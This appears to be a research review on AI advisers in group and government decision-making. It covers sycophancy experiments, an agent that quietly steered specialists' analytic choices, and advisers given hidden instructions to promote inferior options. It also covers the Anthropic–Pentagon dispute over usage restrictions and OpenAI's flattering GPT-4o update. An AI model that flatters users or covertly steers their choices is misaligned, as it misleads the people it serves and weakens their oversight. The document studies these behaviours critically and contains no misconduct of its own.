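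Chen and colleagues suggest that an intermediate share of AI members might help brainstorming groups avoid groupthink by delaying agreement. That seems optimistic. The mixed groups failed to agree because people and models had different habits of description, and nobody gave reasons or learned anything that would improve a decision. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each share of AI players, as the count of human participants shows. A chance event, such as someone thinking of a rabbit early on, could therefore account for part of the difference between groups.

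### What researchers have not yet tried

The three experiments in which a model argued against people differ in ways that matter to anyone designing an AI adviser.

| Experiment | Who sees the objections | What the model knows that others do not | How the researchers judged decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | The whole group | Nothing | Correct predictions |
| Córdova and colleagues | The whole group, or one member at a time | Which subjects each member has private ratings on | Unanimous votes for the best candidate |
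| Lee and colleagues | The whole group | The junior's private messages, in half of the groups | Members' own opinions of the decision |

None of these models had a relevant fact that no group member had. The experiments therefore test whether an AI adviser can draw out what people already know or doubt, but not what it could do when nobody in the group knows that an estimate is wrong. A model that could read other agencies' files might do much better than any of these, or it might repeat those agencies' mistakes.

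No one has tested whether people treat a model's disagreement as authentic dissent. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate would join them and marked its messages with a red skull. Córdova and colleagues instructed their model not to reveal what kind of message it was sending. The unlabelled version had better results, as Nemeth's work would predict, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else. The obvious test would compare a model that objects on instruction with one that gives its own assessment before seeing anyone else's.

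The experiments also lack expert groups. The closest is an experiment, mentioned by Córdova and colleagues, in which professionals from one company developed product ideas. An AI teammate brought individuals up to the level of teams but made no significant difference to teams. Experts might get more out of a model's objections because they can tell good ones from bad ones, but they might also dismiss the model faster.

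The stakes were small. Córdova's participants could earn an extra $1.50, and Lee's seniors controlled part of a gift card. No group had a single leader with the final say, so the experiments did not cover a leader who had announced a preference and whose staff had written the model's instructions. Models tend to conform when they are given other people's opinions, so an AI adviser that has been given the leader's opinion may behave quite differently from the ones in these experiments, which were instructed to object.

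The most serious gap in these experiments may be the lack of evidence on repeated use. No participant used a model for longer than the one sitting in which Chiang's groups worked through eight cases. Even within a twenty-minute discussion, a senior in the 2025 experiment found the AI's counterarguments useful at first but began to ignore them as they continued. A president's advisers meet for years, and they might soon stop reading the model's objections.

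Shao warns that groups of AI models are poor proxies for the way human groups agree or stay divided. They exaggerate agreement, which makes them especially unsuitable for studying dissent, even though simulating all this with models as the ministers would cost little.

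## Experiments on people who take AI advice

Leaders can also consult a model alone before a meeting, and officials can use one to draft the papers for it. No colleague is there to challenge the model's advice or notice its influence. Experiments on people who consult a model alone show three effects. Flattery from the model makes people surer of what they already think. Informative advice moves them toward the evidence, whichever way they were leaning. Deference to the model moves them toward whatever it recommends, whether or not the recommendation is well founded.

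### Flattery after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 AI models approve of what people do. It used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the posters in 51 per cent of cases and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

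The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm people's actions 49 per cent more often than other people do, is probably best read as percentage points. It is close to the simple average of the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47). Nobody can calculate a percentage increase for the Reddit posts, because human approval of them was zero as a result of how the researchers chose them.

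Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would blame them, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with most people. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Some talked to a flattering model, which approved of users about as often as commercial systems do, and the others talked to one that did not flatter.

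People who received flattery felt more in the right than people who did not, by 62 and 43 per cent in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the one with real disputes. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent in the same three experiments. The effects were smallest in the experiment with real disputes, but those effects came from a single conversation.

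Two obvious remedies did not help. Flattery worked equally well whether people believed a person or an AI had written the reply, and a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken it. Flattery worked better on people who thought the adviser was objective, which gives some support to Yarhi-Milo's fear that flattery can pass for objective analysis.

Everyone in these experiments received some reply, so the results show that a flattering adviser is worse than a frank one, but not whether it is worse than having no adviser.

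### Flattering advice that still informs

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot's advice. Each of the roughly 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or whether to support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10 per cent inflation. After reading about each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

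Each participant did some tasks with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic one, and some with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had instructions to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus one to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann looked at the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that without a chat, people inclined to be generous give the stranger $1.80 on average and people inclined to be mean give $0.60. If the averages after a chat are $1.65 and $0.75, the gap has shrunk from $1.20 to $0.90. If flattery pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned, the gap will grow.

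The ordinary chatbot flattered users, offering 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. But the gap between participants was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with a chat than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 per cent expected the gap to grow. The result is an average, however. Only ten of the 30 tasks showed even marginally significant convergence on their own, and one showed divergence.

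The more sycophantic chatbot removed much of this benefit. Choices converged less than with the ordinary chatbot, and the gap was not significantly different from the gap without a chat. The flattery therefore did harm mainly by reducing the benefit people would otherwise have got from the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that the chatbot gave people useful information, and that people who expect some flattery make allowance for it, as in the formal model described earlier. Several findings fit this explanation. The ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. They also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who presumably know better what to expect from it. Extra time to think does not seem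 to explain the result, because longer chats did not produce more convergence. Flattery also did not seem to make criticism easier to accept.

People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, including on questions of taste or morality where nobody could check. A leader's added confidence after talking to a model is therefore poor evidence that the leader has learned something.

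### Why both results can be right

The two papers compare flattering advice with different baselines. Suppose a minister overestimates a plan's chance of success by 10 percentage points. A frank adviser would reduce the error to 4 points, and a flattering but knowledgeable one to 7. An experiment like Cheng's, which compares the flatterer with the frank adviser, would show that flattery left the minister 3 points more overconfident. One like Conlon and Schwardmann's, which compares the flatterer with no adviser, would show that the advice removed 3 points of error. Both results would be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of two chatbots agrees with Cheng's experiments, because the more flattering chatbot was worse.

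The questions also differed. A person describing a quarrel is the model's only source of facts about it, and has a reputation to protect. In most of the economic tasks, the model had, or could derive, information that the user had missed. A leader will ask both kinds of question. "How many aircraft would this take?" resembles the economic tasks, while "Was I right to reject the ambassador's offer?" is much more like the questions about quarrels.

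Cheng's participants trusted a flattering model more than a frank one and were more inclined to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flattered people, with a more sycophantic one, and their participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. People may like the amount of flattery they already get, which would explain both results. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot.

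### Specialists and a coin flip

Most of these participants were members of the public making quick decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues instead tested 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what a policy or treatment caused. The practitioners spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service had made farms more productive, and recommend whether to extend or end it.

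Along the way they had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs;
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences, or the changes in productivity over time;
- whether to estimate the effect for all the cooperative's members or only for the farms enrolled in the service;
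- whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and the participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent's hidden instructions told it to stay honest, not to alter the data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

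The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side when the agent gave its opinion were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

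These results don't show that the specialists chose badly. If two options are equally defensible, an analyst loses little by taking a colleague's suggestion, and the agent had argued honestly for its side. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether people were persuaded or just went along. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard than usual. However, an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the choice of statistical test.

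The agent also improved the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or programming, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An agency that banned such agents to protect its analysts' independence would probably get slower work with more mistakes.

### What reaches the leader's desk

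The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but this had less effect. It changed the share of people recommending a given policy by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). The four technical decisions seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for guessing that everyone made the more popular one.

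This is awkward for a leader who relies on staff to prepare options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the trial, starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. A president makes a similar assumption about his staff when he questions their recommendation. But by then someone has decided what to measure and which cases to count, just as someone had classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile" before Kennedy asked about a limited strike. An agent could influence a dozen such choices in one briefing paper, and the official who signed it might still believe the judgement was their own.

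Asking staff to declare their use of AI would not solve the problem. Most of the specialists accurately remembered which options they had chosen, but their explanations left out the agent's part in the choice. If staff noted at the end of a paper that they had used AI, the leader still would not know where it had affected their choices.

Several departments using the same model could also appear to confirm each other. Suppose five departments must each choose between two equally defensible ways of measuring success. If each picks at random, all five will pick option A about 3 per cent of the time. If all five use a model that favours A and each follows it with a probability of 0.86, they will all pick A 47 per cent of the time. The leader would see five separate studies using the same method and might take this as a sign that the method was right.

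凤凰网 lists two remedies that the researchers suggested. An agent could present the best arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first would at least record what the official originally thought, but it is unlikely to be enough, because many specialists abandoned positions they had already taken. It would also show a sycophantic model which view to agree with.

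Turner suggests having the agent set out each choice, explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and show how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. In this trial, four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent could run them all. If 15 of the versions favoured extending the service, the leader could largely ignore the choice of method. If they split evenly, the recommendation would depend on that choice, and the leader would know which questions to ask.

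Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers, unlike Herdagdelen's agent, argued dishonestly. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 per cent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one. An official's satisfaction with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model serves the official's interests.

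### Several AI advisers at once

People can also consult several AI systems and see whether they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this with 348 people in Japan. Each participant answered one of three questions about 50 cases: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, they made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical programs, each right 70 per cent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

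Three advisers were better than one for predicting income and dating, but only by three or four percentage points. Five were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-member panel.

| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous panel | Switched when the majority was right: split panel | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: split panel |
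|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Most people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer when all three AI advisers were wrong, but most kept it when one adviser dissented. This is the best evidence so far that a dissenting AI can help people keep a correct answer when other AI systems are wrong.

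The same table shows that a dissenter also made people much less likely to accept a correction. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right about 50 per cent of the time if the panel was split and about 55 per cent if it was unanimous. Dissent made them rely more on themselves, and because their first answers were right only 64 per cent of the time, they were often relying on the less accurate judgment. Whether this would help or harm a president depends on whether he knows more or less than his advisers.

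With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks but not significantly in the income task. When the panel split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy on any task, and confidence fell in two of the three. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

Tsuchiya and Baba let the programs disagree naturally rather than deciding when an adviser would dissent. Programs disagree more on hard cases, and people may treat hard cases differently for reasons unrelated to the dissent. A stronger test would add or remove a dissenter on the same case.

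Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, controlled how many AI agents disagreed with each participant. The 127 participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values in a group chat with three copies of GPT-4o. In one condition, all three copies opposed the participant throughout. In another, one copy opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, one copy opposed the participant at the start, and the other two switched from support to opposition one after the other.

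On the factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three copies opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose quickly under unanimous opposition. When the copies that supported them gradually switched sides, confidence rose later but ended higher than when only one copy opposed them. Lee and Lee think this felt like evidence accumulating, although the underlying information had not changed. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

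The condition with two supporters and one dissenter is probably the most relevant to a leader, who is likely to have some agreeable advisers. The dissenter had the least effect on opinions in this condition, but some participants dismissed the supportive copies as "yes-men", thought the dissenter was more independent, and moved toward its view when it gave reasons they could check. Others became suspicious when a copy changed sides without explaining why. An AI adviser that drops an objection during a meeting should therefore probably have to give its reason.

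### Whether knowledge protects people

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and algorithm aversion when they reject it too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting and comparing advice from people with advice from AI. People with the least experience of AI showed slight algorithm aversion. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

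If officials behave the same way, a short course on AI could make some of them defer to it more. But the participants were members of the public, and the AI gave only a simple identification, without an argument. An official who argues with a language model for an hour has many more chances to be persuaded.

Managers who plan a company's strategy are closer to officials in this respect. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment in which 976 managers worked with a system of three AI agents, with GPT-4o, or without AI. Experienced managers who used the agents did better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work did not improve. Experience may teach people which parts of a plausible plan tend to fail, while education may mainly help them follow the argument for it.

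Subject expertise can also help people catch mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, so they finished less.

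This seems to conflict with the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, in which neither research experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But the trial had only fifty people, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The tasks also differed. An expert can recognise an invalid solution by finding the error in it, but when the agent recommends one of two sound methods, the expert's usual checks will find nothing wrong. Many choices in a policy paper are like this, including how far ahead to look and which past cases count as similar.

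### A leader with a fixed view

Most participants in these experiments held only weak opinions, and none had staked a career on them. A leader with a fixed view is harder to persuade. Suppose that two leaders consult an honest adviser whom they expect to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the adviser objects to their plan. A leader who was 60 per cent sure of the plan should now be 27 per cent sure, and would presumably drop it. One who was 95 per cent sure should still be 83 per cent sure. It would take three independent objections to bring the second leader's confidence below 50 per cent, and models with correlated errors cannot easily provide them.

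Informative advice is therefore least likely to change the decision of the leader who most needs it. It may still improve the plan, because a leader who is certain he wants a blockade can be open to advice about where to position the ships.

Flattery cannot raise his confidence much either. If the adviser agrees with him and he takes this as an honest opinion, he goes from 95 to nearly 99 per cent sure. His decision is the same, but it would now take four independent objections instead of three to bring him below even odds. Flattery is probably more dangerous later, once the policy is in trouble. Cheng's flattered participants were less willing to repair a conflict they had helped to cause, and a leader who keeps hearing that he was right has less reason to reverse himself. Both apologising to a friend and ending a war require someone to admit a mistake, but they are very different acts,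 so the comparison is only suggestive.

He is unlikely to defer to a model on the main question, because he already has an answer. His staff may defer to it on smaller questions where neither he nor they have a firm opinion, and their choices could determine how promising his plan looks on paper. Of the three effects, this is the one he is least able to resist by being stubborn, because he would not know it was happening. He could ask for the results under the alternative methods, preferably before his staff know which result he wants.

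## How governments use AI advisers and who controls them

Some of the best public evidence of how the US government uses language models comes from a lawsuit. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company sued. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed, including several about systems that governments usually keep secret.

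### Confirmed use and announcements

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude that year in connection with various military operations. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and contractors have built Claude into other products for the government. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

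None of this shows that a model advised a commander or a president on whether to act. But an analyst's summary can affect a decision long before anyone asks for advice, as the Air Force's papers on the "mobile" missiles did in 1962.

Contracts and launches are weaker evidence because they show which AI tools officials could get, but not how they used them. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. The Pentagon has also released GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites news reports that senior Army officials have begun to use AI in their decisions, which is more direct evidence but still second-hand.

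Less is publicly known about how foreign ministries use AI. When the ban on Anthropic came, the US State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with the company and remove it as a subcontractor. Some of the department's systems probably included Claude, then, but the message does not show what diplomats used it for.

A few leaders have talked about their own use of AI. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion, including to ask whether the government should think the complete opposite. This is roughly what Janis wanted from a devil's advocate. But his office said he gave the chatbots no sensitive information, which would rule out using them for most of the decisions Janis and Allison studied.

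Two governments have given an AI system a formal title. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. That September Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement, a role that involves overseeing tenders rather than advising colleagues. A formal title is not evidence that anyone listens to the system or that it ever disagrees. If the prime minister's staff write its instructions, an AI system could easily be the least independent member of the cabinet.

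### What officials can bargain over

When a government uses an AI adviser, the officials in Allison's bureaucratic politics model can also bargain over who picks the AI model, who writes its standing instructions, who supplies its data, and who sees its answers.

The ban on Anthropic is a rare case of a president rejecting a model for the whole government. President Trump announced it on social media on the afternoon of Friday 27 February. The agency that manages federal purchasing suspended access to Anthropic's models immediately, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Within a week the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut it off too. This fits Krasner's view that presidents can get their way with the bureaucracy when they pay attention.

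Later events fit Allison's view better. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. One reason is that Lin had temporarily blocked the wider ban. MeriTalk reported that month that the company could keep working with civilian agencies but not under Pentagon contracts, yet the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. An agency that badly wants a model can apparently sometimes get it, even from a supplier its own department has blacklisted.

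Standing instructions are text that a model receives before every conversation, and users often don't see them. Elbaum and Panter found that instructions of fewer than fifty words made a small model less aggressive in a simulated crisis. An official who controls these instructions could make an adviser noticeably more hawkish or dovish without speaking in meetings.

Control of data is an older form of power. A department may have good or bad reasons for not sharing its files with a rival's model.

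The people who might see an AI adviser's answers to officials are mainly others in government. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's conversations with its models. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the company has no access to the scores. An official's superiors, however, may be able to see the conversations. If staff think the White House can read their questions, they may not ask a model to list the weaknesses of the President's plan, even if it would have answered frankly.

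Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and the companies that host the model also test it without Anthropic's supervision, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This makes them well placed to check for flattery, but whether they do is not public.

### Sending the president's views down

In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could give presidents more control over the executive branch than any has ever had. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, points out that one person cannot know what the branch's nearly three million civilian employees are all doing. Officials can delay an order or misread it, or may simply not know what the president wants. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

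Rozenshtein's solution, which he describes as a warning, is "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos and recommendations against it, and it would produce a presidential opinion even on subjects the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Somebody would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it.

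Rozenshtein offers one real-world example of a step in this direction. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting office, sent federal employees mass emails about their jobs, and he says it used Meta's Llama 2 to sort the replies. He points out that the same technology could be used to look for loyalty or dissent. He was more careful in a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, saying that he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far the office had got, so this case remains unconfirmed.

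Goldsmith raised several objections in that conversation, which he published in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A president's preferences may be unstable, or may not exist until someone asks him. Officials from different agencies learn from each other when they argue, and sometimes turn up facts the president didn't know. Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein answered that the model would only have to follow the president's wishes better than human subordinates do now, and that whether human deliberation adds something a machine cannot is an empirical question.

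That reply is fair about obedience, but Janis described a different problem. Prendergast's yes-men stop reporting their own findings once they learn the boss's opinion. With TrumpGPT, every official would learn the boss's opinion on every subject before writing anything. This could produce sycophancy even if the model were well trained and working as intended.

A model of the president's preferences could also mislead him about his own interests. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy favoured an air strike. A model based on his preferences at that point would have marked the case for a blockade as out of line with his views, and a cautious official might have dropped it.

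Rozenshtein ends his lecture by asking whether bureaucratic friction, including expert dissent, is worth keeping. He thinks it may protect the country from tyranny. The records of the Bay of Pigs suggest that officials who are slow to go along with a plan are sometimes right, which is a more ordinary reason to keep that friction.

### Sending information up

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expects the more important change to run in the other direction, with agencies sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office that the president would consult as an adviser. He imagines Kennedy receiving the ExComm's recommendations and then asking an AI system for one more opinion.

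He imagines a central interface connected to several specialised agents, each with access to its own classified and unclassified data. There could be one agent for each cabinet department, such as State, Defense and the Treasury, or one for each task, such as briefings, legal analysis and red-teaming.

The choice between these layouts matters more for dissent than DiNapoli's short treatment suggests. Agents that match departments would tend to inherit each department's knowledge and assumptions, so the Defense agent in 1962 would have read the mistaken estimate that the missiles were mobile. A red-team agent with access to every department's files would have had some chance of noticing the error. DiNapoli wants to keep the agents' data separate so that one agent's invented facts don't spread. This is sensible, but it also creates a hidden profile, which groups of models handle badly.

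DiNapoli finds few legal limits on a model that advises the president. Most of the rules on AI in government come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict what data the government could collect, and a federal law on presidential records might require it to keep the president's questions and the model's answers. DiNapoli also wonders whether a president who simply followed the model's recommendations would be abandoning a duty that the Constitution gives to him alone. He cites a survey in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, and a president who never changed his mind would be a worse problem than one who sometimes did so on a model's advice.

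He mentions sycophancy only briefly, as a risk that could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Yet he calls the model inevitable, mainly because company bosses and the president's own subordinates already use AI. This pressure is real, but it would push a president to have a model, not to have one that disagrees with him. The president's staff would choose the model and write its instructions, and they have the same reasons to please him as ever.

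### One model or several

A single model for the leader could compare what different agencies say and find contradictions, which an overworked staff often can't do. But it would also give whoever runs it a great deal of power. Separate models for each agency would preserve more disagreement and suit George's multiple advocacy, but they would also help each agency argue fluently for what it already wanted.

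A rough calculation shows how a shared filter can keep objections from the President. Suppose a plan he likes has a serious flaw, and each of five departments, working independently, has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. If every objection reaches him, he will hear at least one 83 per cent of the time. Now suppose the departments must clear their papers with an AI model that removes this kind of objection half the time.

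| How objections reach the President | Chance that he hears at least one |
|---|---|
| Directly | 83% |
| Through five models that filter independently | 56% |
| Through one model that treats every department's objection alike | 42% |

The filter is equally strict in the last two rows, but the single model does more harm because, when it rejects an objection from one department, it also rejects the same objection from the other four.

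Five models with different names may behave like one if they come from the same supplier. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that shared suppliers could cause ministries, and even allied governments, to make the same mistakes at the same time. Outsiders would find this hard to check because governments don't say which models they rely on.

Goldsmith suggested that a president might want some models to follow the preferences of a defence secretary or secretary of state, whom he had chosen for their expertise, instead of his own. Those secretaries might in turn delegate to people below them. Rozenshtein agreed, and added that a model of the president's preferences is least useful in the White House, where staff can usually ask him directly. A model that had never learned his preferences would be more useful there as a source of dissent.

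### Whether a supplier can keep its terms

Developers decide much of how their models behave, so it matters whether they can keep to a decision that a government dislikes. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented test so far, although it concerned how the military could use the model, not whether the model was too critical.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use in autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing laws were written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that military decisions belonged to the government, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another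 supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception. He also wrote that a hostile company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Lawfare summarises a related concern, that undisclosed guardrails might impose the company's private moral views and put soldiers and civilians at risk.

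In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts, or to compel it to provide the model without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and he applied the label. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

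Two courts then ruled differently on two versions of the label, which rest on different laws. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

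On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

The two findings about control are easier to reconcile than the rulings. A supplier can't technically enforce its contract terms on a classified network, where it can't see how its model is used. But the habits it trains into the model remain after delivery. A developer that wanted government models to be frank would therefore do better to train them that way than to rely on a contract clause, and the customer would find the training harder to remove than the clause.

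A government that wants an agreeable adviser can probably get one by choosing a different model, provided it has several capable suppliers. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. This is only one case, so other suppliers and governments may behave differently, and a future administration might want different terms.

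The Pentagon's stated reasons also suggest how officials might receive an AI model's dissent. If a model produces arguments against an air strike, a defence secretary may wonder whether they identify a real weakness in the plan or reflect the developer's views on war. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could justify the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Objections from a distrusted supplier's model will need evidence that officials can check themselves.

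### How a model in use became a flatterer

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. They posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and encouraging bad decisions. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

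A few days later, the company explained that it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's ratings come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues worried most about ratings of this kind.

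Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, giving the testers' concern too little weight. Janis would have recognised this kind of decision, although the company's account doesn't suggest that anyone suppressed a doubt.

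A government system would fail differently. According to Lin's order, a deployed Claude model is static, so it can't drift toward flattery on its own, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. This protects an agency from a careless update of the kind OpenAI released. But OpenAI learned of its mistake within days because a huge number of people used the model and could complain about it publicly. A few hundred officials with security clearances could not post screenshots, and the supplier could not read their conversations. They might also be less inclined to complain about a model that kept praising their plans.

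On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article on the dangers of AI sycophancy, which Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article blamed sycophancy on the way developers train models and on user feedback. It warned that a sycophantic model could validate choices a commander had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and that this would make tactical and strategic miscalculations more likely as generative AI spread into command, intelligence and wargaming.

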